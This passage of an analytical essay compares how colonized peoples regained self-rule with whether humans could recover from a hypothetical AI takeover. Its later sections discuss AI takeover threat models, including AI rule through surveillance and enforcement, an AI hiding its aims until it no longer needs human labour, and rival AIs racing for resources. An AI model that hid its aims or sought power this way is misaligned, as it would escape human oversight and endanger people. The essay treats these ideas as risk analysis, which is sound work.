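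Bolivia is evidence against the idea that conquered people regain their freedom when their rulers need their labor. Indigenous people remained the largest part of the population, and the mines and estates depended on their work. But after independence in 1825, creoles ran the country and took over much of the Indigenous villages' land. Most Indigenous people could not vote until a revolution in 1952, because the law excluded those who couldn't read.

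### Land loss in the United States

*Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* (Farrell, Burow and colleagues, 2021) gives the most thorough estimate of Native American land loss. It uses treaties, court claims and tribes' own records to identify the present-day counties where each people once lived, then compares this territory with the tribal areas on current census maps.

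Native peoples had a documented presence across 7.0 million square kilometres of the United States, excluding Alaska and Hawaii. They now have a recognized presence in 427,000 square kilometres, 93.9% less. The paper's headline figure is higher, at 98.9%, because it counts each place once for every people that lived there. About 42% of the peoples in the data have no recognized land. The others have on average 2.6% of their former area, and half of them have 0.4% or less.

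These figures are rough. Farrell and colleagues counted a whole county if a people had any territory in it, which exaggerates the earlier holdings, though gaps in the records understate them. The current total includes large areas of Oklahoma where non-Native owners hold most of the land. No plausible correction would change the conclusion that the loss was nearly total.

The land where tribes ended up was an average of 239 kilometres from their old territory. Farrell and colleagues found that it has nearly two more days a year above 38°C and 23% less rain than the old territory, and is less likely to lie over oil or gas. Tribes also lost much of their land after they had stopped fighting. An 1887 law divided reservations into private plots and opened the "surplus" to settlers. By 1934, tribes had lost about 90 million acres, nearly two-thirds of what they had held when the law passed.

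### The Mapuche and Patagonia

The Mapuche kept Spain out of southern Chile for more than two centuries, but were later conquered by the Chilean republic. Chile began moving its line of forts south in 1862, and its army advanced again in 1881 after recent victories over Peru. The Mapuche united in an uprising that November but lost, and by 1883 Chile held their whole territory. Over the following decades, officials confined about 80,000 people to some 3,000 small reserves covering around half a million hectares, roughly 5% of the old Mapuche lands.

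In 1879, Argentina sent General Julio Roca with about 6,000 soldiers against the Mapuche and other peoples of the Pampas and northern Patagonia. Roca reported more than 1,300 warriors killed and more than 10,000 people captured, most of them women and children. The government had paid for the campaign by selling bonds that buyers could exchange for conquered land. It sent many captives to work on sugar estates in the far north or as servants in Buenos Aires, often separating parents from children. This fits Wolfe's observation that settlers who would not rely on native workers in the workers' own country would use them elsewhere.

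Sheep ranchers reached Tierra del Fuego in the 1880s, and some of them paid hunters to kill the Selk'nam who lived there. Killings and disease reduced the Selk'nam from perhaps 4,000 people to a few hundred within about forty years. The Selk'nam have living descendants, although many books called them extinct. Chile legally recognized them as a people in 2023.

The Mapuche held out against Spain for centuries, but lost their independence to Chile and Argentina within about twenty years. The two republics had advantages that Spain had lacked, including railways, telegraphs and breech-loading rifles. They also had more to gain, because they could sell the land to their own citizens and use it for wheat and livestock, while Spain had paid for a distant frontier that produced little. They attacked from both sides of the Andes, which left the Mapuche few places to retreat.

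### Tasmania

Probably 4,000 to 6,000 people lived in Tasmania when the British arrived in 1803, though estimates vary. The colony was small until the government began granting large areas of grassland to sheep farmers. By 1830 the island had about 24,000 colonists and a million sheep. The Aboriginal Tasmanians attacked farms that had taken over their hunting grounds, and the colonists hunted them in return. In the worst years, from about 1824 to 1831, the Tasmanians killed more than 200 colonists and lost several times as many of their own people.

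In October 1830 the governor sent about 2,200 men across the settled districts in a long line to drive the remaining Aboriginal Tasmanians onto a peninsula, but they caught only two people. George Augustus Robinson, a builder who had learned some of the local languages, then persuaded most of the survivors to surrender. The government moved about 200 of them to Flinders Island, where most died of disease. The 47 who were left returned to the Tasmanian mainland in 1847.

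Aboriginal Tasmanians outlived Truganini, whom newspapers called the last of her people when she died in 1876. Fanny Cochrane Smith lived until 1905 and recorded songs in her own language. Other Aboriginal women had children with seal hunters on the islands north of Tasmania, and their descendants formed a community that still exists. In the 2021 census, about 30,000 people in Tasmania, over 5% of its population, described themselves as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander. Some have ancestors from elsewhere in Australia, and Aboriginal organizations dispute some of the others' claims to be Aboriginal.

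Aboriginal Tasmanians survived, although people long believed they had died out, but they lost almost all political power. Since 1995 the state has returned less than 1% of Tasmania's land to Aboriginal ownership. The British did not need Tasmanian workers because they brought tens of thousands of convicts.

### Harm that outlasts the rulers

A people can also get rid of a ruler and still be poorer because of that rule. Dell (2010), in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, measured this effect for the mita, a draft that forced a seventh of the men in some districts to work in the mines from 1573 to 1812.

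The economist Melissa Dell compared places close to the draft's boundary, where villages just inside had to send workers and those just outside sent none. Comparing all the districts that sent men with the rest of Peru would mislead, because those districts were mostly high in the mountains and might have been poor anyway. She used only a stretch of the boundary in southern Peru where altitude, ethnic mix and the tribute that Spain had assessed just before the draft were similar on both sides. Her statistical model allowed living standards to change gradually from place to place, and she tested for a sudden jump at the boundary. If nothing else changed suddenly there, the draft must have caused the jump.

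In 2001, household consumption was around 25% lower on the side that had sent workers. Stunted growth was about 6 percentage points more common among children there. The evidence on children is stronger because it comes from about 100,000 pupils within 50 kilometres of the boundary, compared with about 1,000 households for consumption. In Dell's most flexible model, the consumption gap was about as large but no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

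Results like these deserve some caution. *The standard errors of persistence* (Kelly, 2019) re-examined 27 studies of history's long-run effects and found that, in most of them, randomly generated geographic patterns often fitted the data better than the historical cause did. Comparing close neighbours reduces this problem but does not remove it. Some of the gap might also arise because the people who moved away to escape the draft differed from those who stayed.

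Dell's explanation is that Spain discouraged large private estates in the draft districts because they would have competed with the mines for workers. Elsewhere, estate owners had secure property and used their political connections to get roads. After the draft ended, Peru abolished the villages' communal landholding without giving villagers enforceable titles. Outsiders seized much of the land, and villagers rebelled repeatedly. If this explanation is right, independent Peru did part of the damage, in districts that the draft had left vulnerable.

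The 25% gap measures only the extra harm of one institution, not the total effect of Spanish rule, because Spain ruled both sides of the line. That harm was still detectable 177 years after Spain's last large army in Peru surrendered, so subjugation may keep harming people long after it ends. But continuing poverty does not prove that the old ruler is still in control.

### Partial returns of power

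Some peoples in settler states have regained part of their self-government. The United States recognizes more than 570 tribes, many of which have their own courts and police. But Congress claims the power to overrule the tribes. In the 1950s and 1960s it withdrew recognition from more than 100 of them, including the Menominee of Wisconsin. It restored the Menominee's recognition in 1973, after they had campaigned for years.

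The biggest recent gain came from *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), in which the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Congress had never abolished the Muscogee (Creek) Nation's reservation. Oklahoma therefore could not prosecute Jimcy McGirt, a Seminole citizen, for crimes committed there. Other courts applied the same reasoning to neighbouring reservations, which together cover more than 40% of the state. Nobody had to give up land, but tribal courts took on many more cases. The Choctaw courts' caseload had grown by 1,000% six years later, according to KGOU's *6 years post-McGirt ruling, Choctaw court system managing caseload expanded by 1,000%* (2026).

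The Supreme Court partly reversed course in 2022, when it let Oklahoma prosecute non-Native people for crimes against Native people on reservations. Lower courts are still deciding how far tribal authority reaches. In October 2026 a federal court ruled 2–1 against the Pawnee Nation in a dispute over environmental authority on tribal lands (Wild, 2026, *Court Upholds Environmental Protection Agency's Authority Over Tribal Lands in Oklahoma*). The next month, an appeals court took up two cases, one on the status of the Osage reservation and the other on the Muscogee Nation's authority over citizens of other tribes (Pablo, 2026, *U.S. appeals court to hear two major Oklahoma tribal sovereignty cases*).

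In Canada, the Inuit negotiated the creation of Nunavut, a territory of about two million square kilometres established in 1999. About 85% of its people are Inuit. The Inuit own around 350,000 square kilometres of it outright, in exchange for giving up their claims to the rest. Nunavut has an elected government, but most of its money comes from Ottawa. Few other Canadians wanted to live there, so the majority gave up relatively little in the agreement.

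New Zealand set up the Waitangi Tribunal in 1975 to investigate breaches of the 1840 treaty, and in 1985 let it examine claims dating back to 1840. The government has since agreed to settlements worth more than NZ$2 billion, along with apologies and the return of some land. By most estimates, the settlements are worth a few per cent of what Māori lost.

These gains are now in dispute. *Where political parties stand on Te Tiriti o Waitangi* (Rātana, 2026) describes a split between parties that want to entrench the treaty and parties that want to curb its role. In September 2026 the government introduced three bills aimed at references to the treaty in law, according to *MAD END-OF-TERM TIRITI DASH* (Tukaki, 2026). The November election left the governing coalition one seat short of a majority. *A lot now weighs on a few shoulders* (Tahana, 2026) reports that two of the coalition's three parties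 want to abolish both the tribunal and the Māori seats in parliament. Preliminary results gave people of Māori descent about 27% of all seats, according to *Meet the nine new Māori MPs entering parliament* (Rātana, 2026). That is well above their share of the population, but these MPs belong to several parties and cannot block a law by themselves.

Australia's first treaty may have an even shorter life. The state of Victoria signed it with the First Peoples' Assembly in November 2025. The Australian Human Rights Institute's *The new Victorian government has vowed to repeal the First Nations Treaty* explains that an act of parliament gave it legal force and set up Gellung Warl, a body that includes the elected assembly, a monitor of government performance and an institution that records the history of colonization. A year later, the opposition won a landslide. Brennan (2026), in *New Vic Premier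 removes Indigenous flags from briefing room*, reports that the new premier, Jess Wilson, confirmed plans to repeal the treaty and put the saving at A$1 billion over ten years. Pakana, in *The Mission*, describes a commitment to repeal it within 100 days.

In response, Gellung Warl (2026) called the treaty "an act of unity and peace" and offered to work with the government. It has little else to bargain with, since Indigenous people are about 1% of Victorians.

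### Whose consent?

Most of these gains depended on the settler majority's consent, though not always on its current opinion. Oklahoma fought McGirt's case and lost because of promises the United States had made to the Muscogee in the nineteenth century. Old treaties can therefore protect a weak people from hostile neighbours if judges enforce them. But the Supreme Court also said that Congress could abolish the reservation with a clear enough law.

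The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples did not restore these peoples' independence. It recognizes a right to self-government, but it is not binding and rules out breaking up existing states. The General Assembly adopted it in 2007 by 144 votes to four. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it, but all four later endorsed it.

In a 2022 referendum, Chileans rejected a draft constitution that would have made the country a "plurinational" state with self-governing Indigenous territories. About 62% voted against it, though many objected to other parts of the very long document. The Mapuche, at around a tenth of the population, were too few to pass it on their own.

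Indigenous Bolivians needed much less help. In the 2001 census, 62% of adults identified as Indigenous. Mass protests drove out one president in 2003 and another in 2005, and in 2006 Evo Morales, an Aymara former coca grower, became president. A new constitution in 2009 recognized 36 Indigenous languages and allowed self-governing Indigenous areas. Morales lost office in 2019 after a disputed election. His party returned to power a year later but lost badly in 2025. The winner, Rodrigo Paz, did well in the Indigenous highlands, so his victory was closer to an ordinary change of government than to a reconquest.

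### Numbers and need

Self-rule returned most often where the conquered people stayed a majority and the conqueror needed their work.

| Territory | Conquered people's share of the population | Rulers' need for their labour | Political outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Nearly all | High | Independence, 1947 |
| Algeria | About 90% (1954) | High | Independence, 1962 |
| South Africa | About 77% (1996) | High | Majority rule, 1994 |
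| Bolivia | About 62% (2001) | High | Creole rule from 1825; Indigenous president, 2006 |
| Nunavut | About 85% | Low | Territorial government within Canada |
| New Zealand | About 18% (2023) | Low | Seats in parliament and settlements |
| Southern Chile | About 10% of Chileans (2017) | Low | No self-government |
| Tasmania | About 5% (2021) | Low | Small returns of land |
| United States | About 3% (2020) | Low | Tribal governments subject to Congress |

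A conquered people's numbers seem to matter more than whether the colonisers needed them. In The Pinky Show's interview *What is settler colonialism*, Wolfe stressed that Indigenous people in settler societies become a minority and then have to survive and resist absorption. A minority can vote, sue and protest, but it can't outvote everyone else or expel them. It is hard to see how the Sioux or the Mapuche could regain full independence unless their neighbours agreed to it, though no settler state has lasted long enough to count as permanent, and many of the conquered peoples are growing in number.

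Fiji is an exception to the rule about need. The British brought in about 60,000 Indian labourers for its sugar plantations and protected most Fijian land from sale. Indigenous Fijians were slightly less than half the population at independence in 1970, but they still own more than 80% of the land. British officials chose to protect them, partly because ruling through Fijian chiefs was cheap.

The size of a conquered population is also hard to separate from the ruler's need for its labour, because a ruler that needs workers has a reason to keep them alive. Spanish officials drafted miners from only some of Peru's districts partly because, as Dell notes, forced labour risked destroying the native population, as earlier mining ventures had done in the Caribbean. The Spaniards there had needed the Taíno to mine gold, but worked them to death and then bought enslaved Africans to replace them.

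## Whether AI rulers would need the people they ruled

The Taíno lost what little bargaining power they had once the Spaniards could buy other workers. If machines could do all the work after an AI takeover, everyone might be in the same position. Colonized peoples sometimes regained self-rule because their rulers needed them. Whether people could regain it from an AI would depend on how much the AI needed them, and for how long.

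### What colonial rulers needed

Colonial rulers got labour, taxes, soldiers, officials and information from their subjects. Britain relied on Indians for all of these, and by 1945 it doubted that they would keep cooperating. Spain needed Andean men to mine its silver and relied on Andean lords to supply them.

A small ruling group often learns of a plot from informers the plotters trusted, though informers get less attention than miners or soldiers. In August 1680, leaders of several Pueblo villages warned the Spanish governor in Santa Fe that a revolt was coming, and his men caught two of the runners carrying the knotted cords that counted the days until it began. The rebels had to strike early but still won.

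People whose work a ruler needs can gain leverage by refusing to do it, but only if many of them refuse at once. Spain could replace one runaway miner, but Britain could not have replaced the whole Indian police force. A population also has less leverage if the ruler needs only a small part of it. A ruler that relied on ten thousand technicians could ignore a strike by everybody else, and could use rewards or threats to keep the technicians working.

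### Whether a conqueror has a reason to keep people alive

In the interview with Carl Shulman, Patel argues that colonizers have had a reason not to exterminate the people they conquer, because much of a territory's value lies in what its population produces. An AI that ran its own mines and factories would not have this reason.

Patel credits this argument to Shulman, but Shulman replies only "That depends" and turns to what an attacker could lose by fighting. A lion that attacks a neighbour may die in the attempt, even if it has no use for the neighbour. Shulman then says that if an AI had a compact set of machines that could rebuild industry without human help, it could recover from losing nearly everything else. Until it had those machines, killing people would mean losing the workers it needed to build its robots.

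Patel's argument holds for Peru but not for Tasmania, where the British wanted only the land. It also doesn't show that a self-sufficient AI would kill anyone. Having no reason to keep people alive isn't itself a reason to kill them, though the resources they used or the trouble they could cause might be.

### States that need their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), which Duvenaud co-wrote, gives a fuller version of his argument that states serve their citizens partly because they need them. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs a large army has a reason to extend political rights. Tax collection works mostly because people pay without being forced. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who may refuse an order to shoot.

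AI could remove each of these needs without any AI seizing power. If AI companies did most of the work, they would pay most of the taxes. Automated police and weapons would not refuse orders out of sympathy with a crowd. Governments and companies would adopt AI because their competitors were adopting it. Elections might continue but have less and less effect.

Kulveit and colleagues' main precedent is the rentier state, which gets its income from a source such as oil instead of from taxing its people. Such states can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and give less attention to everyone else. Paying everyone an income out of AI profits might not solve the problem, because people would depend on a state that no longer needed them. *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on AI use and argues that governments should enact it before they lose their reason to care about citizens.

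The evidence from oil is mixed. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards, and political scientists disagree about whether oil makes dictatorship more likely. Several Gulf monarchies treat their own citizens generously, although foreign workers do most of the work. But these monarchies still need officials and soldiers, so they are weak evidence about a state that needs nobody.

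States don't treat people well only because they need them. Most rich countries pay pensions to people who will never work again, because voters care about their parents and expect to grow old themselves. Kulveit and colleagues may therefore exaggerate how much people's treatment depends on their economic usefulness. But pensioners are safe because people with power care about them, and an AI might not care about anyone.

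They also compare the possible future of human culture with the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate work and share it more widely, but their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live. Human culture could flourish in the same way while AI systems made the important decisions.

### Whether people would still be worth trading with

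Economists have a well-known argument that better machines would not make people useless. It relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the better one has limited time and gains by concentrating on the work where its lead is largest. *AGI will not make labor worthless* defends a similar conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people can.

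Suppose the only jobs are making circuit boards and cleaning solar panels:

| Worker | Boards made per hour | Panels cleaned per hour | Boards given up to clean one panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Robot | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Improved robot | 10 | 50 | 0.2 |

The ordinary robot is faster at both jobs, but in the time it takes to clean one panel it could have made two boards. If the AI that owns it gives a person one board for each panel they clean, the person can clean 16 panels in an eight-hour day and earn 16 boards, twice as many as they could have made alone. The AI gains too, because it gives away 16 boards, whereas using the robot to clean those panels would have meant making 32 fewer.

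Suppose that the person's food, housing and other upkeep cost 12 boards a day, so they can live on 16. Then the AI builds the improved robot, which gives up only a fifth of a board for each panel it cleans, so the AI will pay no more than that for cleaning. The person now does better by making boards, but can make only eight a day, which is too few to cover their upkeep. This is true even though they still have a comparative advantage, now in boards, and the AI would still gain by cleaning panels in exchange for them.

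This is roughly what happened to horses. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that people still keep them, mostly for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car. New jobs may appear for people, as they have in the past, but comparative advantage does not guarantee enough of them or a living wage. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* likewise says that the principle shows who should do which task, "not what anyone gets paid".

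Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* explains why pay might fall that low. Investment can multiply AI workers quickly, but some inputs to production, such as land, may be much harder to multiply. Each additional worker then has less to work with. Suppose, for example, that output is proportional to *N*^0.7 × *T*^0.3, where *N* is the number of workers, human or artificial, and *T* is the fixed supply of land and other scarce resources. One more worker then adds an amount proportional to (*T*/*N*)^0.3. If AI multiplied the workforce by 100, that amount would fall by about 75%.

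Better technology could prevent this fall if it made the whole economy about four times as productive. AI might well achieve that, so wages could rise for some time. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that the cost of staying alive could rise too, because AI systems would compete with people for land, energy and raw materials. For example, a field that feeds ten families might be worth more as a site for solar panels.

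People who owned land or shares could live without wages, as long as the AI respected their property.

### Taking instead of trading

Comparative advantage explains why trade is better than no dealings, but it leaves out the possibility that the stronger party will take what the weaker one has.

In the example, the AI gained 16 boards a day by trading with one person. Suppose the person also owned land that could power machines making 100 boards a day, and that seizing and guarding it would use resources worth 30 boards a day. Taking the land would bring the AI a net 70 boards a day. In general, taking brings more than trading when *R* − *C* is greater than *G*, where *R* is the value of what the weaker party owns, *C* is the value of the resources needed to take and hold it, and *G* is the gain from trade. Spain gave the Comanches presents in the 1780s because taking and holding what they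 owned would have required a lot of resources (a high *C*).

In what is now western Canada, the Hudson's Bay Company bought furs from Cree and other native hunters for about two hundred years. It needed the hunters alive, and during a smallpox epidemic in 1837 and 1838 its traders vaccinated many of them. Canada took over the territory in 1870 because it wanted land for farmers and a railway rather than the furs the Cree could still supply. When the bison herds collapsed about ten years later, officials withheld food from starving people to make them move onto reserves.

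AI systems that traded with one another might want secure property rights, and might protect human property to avoid setting a dangerous precedent. American history makes this less reassuring, because settlers had secure property rights among themselves while taking land from native peoples. AI systems could likewise respect one another's property without respecting that of humans.

### Whether people could rebel

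Even people whose work a ruler does not need can make trouble, and the ruler may decide that suppressing them is not worth the effort and leave. Patel suggests that the Vietcong and the Taliban are proof of this, since both outlasted an American army with vastly better weapons. Shulman replies that American forces could destroy any fixed position they chose, and that they failed to suppress the insurgents because of ethical, legal and reputational limits.

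The history supports only part of this. The United States did hold back in Vietnam, but mainly in choosing where to fight. It never invaded the north, largely because it feared China would send an army, as it had in Korea. Inside South Vietnam, the Americans fought with far less restraint. They dropped more bombs on Indochina than they had in all of the Second World War, and estimates of the Vietnamese dead range from about one million to more than three million.

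A greater problem was working out whom to attack. From 1967, the Phoenix Program tried to identify the civilians who organized the Vietcong. Officials counted more than 80,000 people killed, captured or persuaded to defect, but informers had denounced some to settle private quarrels, and many others were minor figures. The historian Lewis Sorley argues that the Americans and South Vietnamese had largely beaten the insurgents by the early 1970s, and that the south fell because the US Congress cut its aid. Other historians put more weight on the weakness of the Saigon government, which too few people were willing to fight for. In either case, the war ended in 1975 when North Vietnam's regular army invaded with tanks, so the guerrillas did not win it alone.

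Afghanistan is a better test because two very different armies occupied it. Soviet troops fought there from 1979 to 1989 with few of the limits Shulman describes. They bombed villages and destroyed crops and irrigation works. Estimates of the Afghan dead range from half a million to two million, and more than five million people fled the country. The Soviet Union still could not defeat the rebels, who had bases in Pakistan and American weapons.

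The Americans were more restrained after 2001, but this does not explain why their Afghan allies collapsed. Carter Malkasian, a historian who advised American commanders there, argues that the Taliban inspired its fighters by claiming to defend Islam against foreign occupiers. Afghan soldiers and police were less willing to die for a government installed by foreigners. In August 2021 the Afghan army and police, which had about 300,000 members on paper, dissolved within weeks, and Kabul fell almost without a fight.

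Foreign refuges, poor information and unreliable local allies contributed to these defeats at least as much as the occupiers' scruples, so Shulman is too quick to explain them by scruples. But this strengthens his conclusion about AI, because a dominant AI might face none of those problems. Lyall and Wilson found that armies did worse when they knew less about local people, and an AI could know a great deal about them.

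Shulman points out that billions of smartphones already contain cameras and microphones, and that AI could examine everything they recorded. It could use other means to find people who avoided such devices, and could punish rebels almost immediately. He concludes that "insurgency is not the way to avoid an AI takeover" and that people would have to prevent the takeover much earlier. *AGI and Lock-in* adds that an AI regime with a dominant economy could build loyal AI systems that far outnumbered humans. It could then easily watch everyone, which might be enough to stop people from building powerful weapons or a rival regime.

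The British in India had nothing like this, with only one senior official for about every 200,000 people. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, came closer to what Shulman imagines. It had about 90,000 employees in a country of 16 million, or one for every 180 people, and even more part-time informers.

The Stasi knew a great deal about the opposition in East Germany, but the government still fell in 1989. On 9 October that year, about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig and the security forces did not shoot. Surveillance helps a ruler only if someone acts on what it finds. Soviet forces did so after 1944, when they used informers and deported hundreds of thousands of people to crush armed resistance in Lithuania and western Ukraine within about ten years.

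An AI with machines to enforce its orders would not depend on human police to obey. If it still relied on human police, they might disobey, and people would have much the same chance as the crowd in Leipzig. Open rebellion therefore looks feasible only while AI needs human enforcers, or if some of its machines refuse to act.

### How long an AI would need people

Shulman grants that AI would at first depend on supply chains full of human workers and on large data centres that people could find and destroy. He thinks these weaknesses would help people somewhat if AI systems revealed their aims early, but workers cannot use their bargaining power if they don't know they are in a conflict.

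Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organization that tests AI systems, has proposed a definition of when this dependence would end. AI would be self-sufficient if AI systems could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human died. They would have to mine quartz, turn it into chips, run power stations and repair everything that broke. In January 2026 she thought this might happen within five years and more likely than not would happen within ten.

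Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about this forecast in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee's main reason is that machines often take many years to go from working in a demonstration to being cheap, durable and common. Human hands have delicate touch, heal themselves and last for decades. A robot whose elbow motor fails every week would not replace a worker. Cotra thinks the main limit on today's humanoid robots is their intelligence, which is improving quickly. She also thinks a very capable AI might invent something better than humanoid robots, perhaps small machines more like living cells.

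They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving only the machines and the textbooks. The rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because the thousands of workers who knew the settings for particular machines would be gone. Cotra answers that companies have good reason to train AI on such knowledge, since chip plants cannot keep up with demand. An AI could also learn the missing parts by trial and error.

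Recent results in robotics give both of them some support. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's most capable model for turning images and instructions into a robot's movements. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, reported that a humanoid robot using the company's models picked metal parts from bins and placed them in the right order on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. It succeeded 96% of the time, though the company did not publish the number or length of the trials.

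A 96% success rate is impressive but would leave work for people. If failures are independent, such a robot has only about a 13% chance of completing 50 tasks in a row. Results also vary widely between tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the new model closed a toolbox in 93% of attempts but swept rubbish into a dustpan in only 52%. The earlier model had failed at both tasks every time.

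Humanoid robot production is growing fast from a low base. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) reports an estimate from the market research firm IDC that manufacturers shipped nearly 25,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026) gives a fuller account of the same figures, in which 69% of the robots went to research and education, performances, and government centres that collect training data, rather than to ordinary jobs. By comparison, factories around the world installed about 542,000 conventional industrial robots in 2024, according to Kitson's *Seven thousand humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025* (2026).

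Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to keep today's AI running. IDC expects manufacturers to ship more than 750,000 humanoid robots in 2030. If they kept making 750,000 a year from then on, they would need more than 13 years to make even ten million. If production doubled every year, they would pass ten million in 2033. Both calculations assume that each robot replaces one worker and never wears out, so Lee's doubts about durability matter more than the forecast for any single year.

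### Control before self-sufficiency

An AI could rule people while it still needed them, as Spain did. Cotra thinks AI systems might take over the world and keep firm control while people still did important physical work. Lee can imagine an AI running a whole society a decade or more before robots could do everything, by directing workers who wear cameras and earpieces and do exactly as they are told. He hopes people would refuse to live that way.

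Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that, even without a takeover, AI will direct people's physical work before factories are fully automated, because directing people requires advances only in AI's mental abilities. This would weaken the position of skilled workers. Andean lords were useful to Spain partly because they knew their communities much better than Spanish officials did. An AI that guided every worker and recorded the results would gradually learn what the workers knew, so workers who cooperated would help to make themselves replaceable.

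Workers could refuse to cooperate, but this might be harder for them than it was for colonial subjects. Most people in Spanish Peru and British India lived in farming villages that could have fed themselves without the empire. People today get their food, water and medicine through supply chains that depend on electricity and computers. If AI ran those systems, a general strike might hurt the strikers before it hurt the AI.

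People's bargaining power would also shrink as automation advanced. Cotra thinks it matters a great deal whether an AI needs a million people or only a thousand. A million people can't easily keep a secret or agree to serve an unpopular ruler, but a ruler might find a thousand willing helpers or force a thousand people to help. Once a thousand were enough, everyone else could no longer stop AI rule by refusing to work.

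### From extractive colony to settler colony

If an AI took over while it still needed millions of workers, its rule would at first look more like an extractive colony. Like Spain, which governed through native lords, the AI would probably govern through existing states and companies, because they can already organize people. It would have a reason to keep most workers alive, though not to treat them well. People would also have their best chance of political recovery during this period, because the AI would still depend on human workers, officials and police.

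As machines took over the work, AI rule would increasingly resemble a settler colony. The AI might still want land, energy and minerals, but it would have little use for the people living there. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman describes a future in which economic growth no longer depends on the number of humans but on how fast machines can copy themselves, perhaps every few months. The settlers who overwhelmed the Mapuche could grow in number only through births and migration, so machines that could build more machines might outnumber people much faster than those settlers did.

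The chance of recovery would depend heavily on how long the extractive period lasted. Suppose the yearly chance of ending AI rule were 1% while the AI needed people and zero afterwards. The total chance would be about 10% if the AI needed people for ten years and 39% if it needed them for fifty. The 1% is about the rate at which the territories Wimmer and Feinstein studied became nation-states, but it is only an illustration, since nobody has measured such a rate for AI. The Indian National Congress needed decades to win independence, and people under AI rule might have only a few years to organize.

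The extractive period might never happen. If an AI hid its aims until it was self-sufficient, it would no longer need people by the time it took power from them.

AI rulers that did not need people might still let them live. Shulman notes that keeping humanity alive would take only a small share of a powerful AI's resources. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's energy, so an AI that could use the rest of the solar system might leave people most of the planet and give up little. That arrangement would resemble Nunavut, where the Inuit kept a large territory that few other people wanted. But the Earth's resources are the closest and would probably be the first that an AI used. In the years before it could expand into space, it might have no need for people and find that they obstructed its use of those resources.

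## Whether AI rule could be divided, changed or outlasted

Once an AI no longer needed people, they could not free themselves by refusing to work for it. But colonized peoples sometimes gained from events they had done little to cause, such as a rival attacking their ruler, a new government taking over, or people in the ruling country coming to think that empire was wrong. Similar events might happen under AI rule, and a regime that lasted long enough might also fail through its own faults.

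*AGI and Lock-in* lists both foreign intervention and the deaths of rulers as causes of instability. Foreign intervention greatly affected colonial empires, but rulers' deaths had surprisingly little effect.

### Rival powers

Every colonial empire had other powers outside it. France could help the American rebels, and the United States could pressure the Dutch, because neither belonged to the empire it was acting against. Foreign countries can also weaken a regime by doing well. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because societies abroad were richer and happier. Japan's defeat of Russia in 1905 similarly encouraged nationalists under colonial rule, from Egypt to Vietnam, because an Asian country had beaten a European empire.

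A worldwide AI regime would have no foreign enemies, and its subjects would have no free country to look to for help. No government has ever ruled the whole world, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this is weak evidence about the future, because the technology to run a world government is recent.

Japan's earlier history suggests how long a regime can resist change if outsiders leave it alone. From the 1630s the ruling Tokugawa shoguns allowed very little foreign contact. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an account in which they also almost completely suppressed the use of guns, though many historians think guns stayed more common than that. Falling behind in weapons did the shoguns no harm for two centuries. After American warships arrived in 1853, the government hurried to rearm, and by 1868 it had fallen. A worldwide AI regime could hold back any technology it feared without risking a challenge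 from better-armed outsiders.

### Several AI rulers

AI rule might be divided among several systems of similar strength that compete with each other, as Spain, Britain and France did in the Americas. It is hard to predict whether this would help people, because rivalry between empires affected different colonized peoples in very different ways.

Some peoples benefited from rivalry between colonial powers. Britain and France gave presents and gunpowder to the native nations around the Great Lakes to keep them as allies. After the French surrendered Canada in 1760, the British commander, Jeffrey Amherst, cut these supplies because he no longer had to compete for the nations' friendship. The nations attacked in 1763 and captured eight forts, and Britain went back to giving presents. Ethiopia obtained rifles from France, Russia and Italy, and used them to defeat an Italian invasion at Adwa in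 1896. Siam, now Thailand, lost territory to both Britain and France but stayed independent, partly because neither wanted the other to have the rest.

For other peoples, war between colonial powers only replaced one ruler with another. When the United States went to war with Spain in 1898, it brought the exiled Filipino rebel leader Emilio Aguinaldo home, and his forces surrounded the Spaniards in Manila. The Filipinos declared independence, but the United States bought the islands from Spain for $20 million, fought its former allies for more than three years, and stayed until 1946. When the victors of the First World War shared out Germany's colonies, South Africa took over what is now Namibia and kept it until 1990. The war also killed many people who had no stake in it, including roughly 100,000 African porters working for the British army in East Africa, most of whom died of disease.

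Rivalry between colonial powers helped local people most when they had something the rivals wanted and could not easily take. Competing AIs might likewise seek people's support while human workers, soldiers or governments could still affect which AI won. Once machines worked, fought and governed better than people did, people would have little to offer either side.

Rivalry between AIs might then be more dangerous than rule by one. In a reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Christiano names conflict between powerful AI systems as the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. He argues that an AI with no rivals would gain almost nothing by expanding a few days sooner, but one racing an equal could win a much larger share of all resources and might not slow down to keep people alive. Soares doubts that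 such struggles would last long, because he expects one AI to gain a decisive lead quickly.

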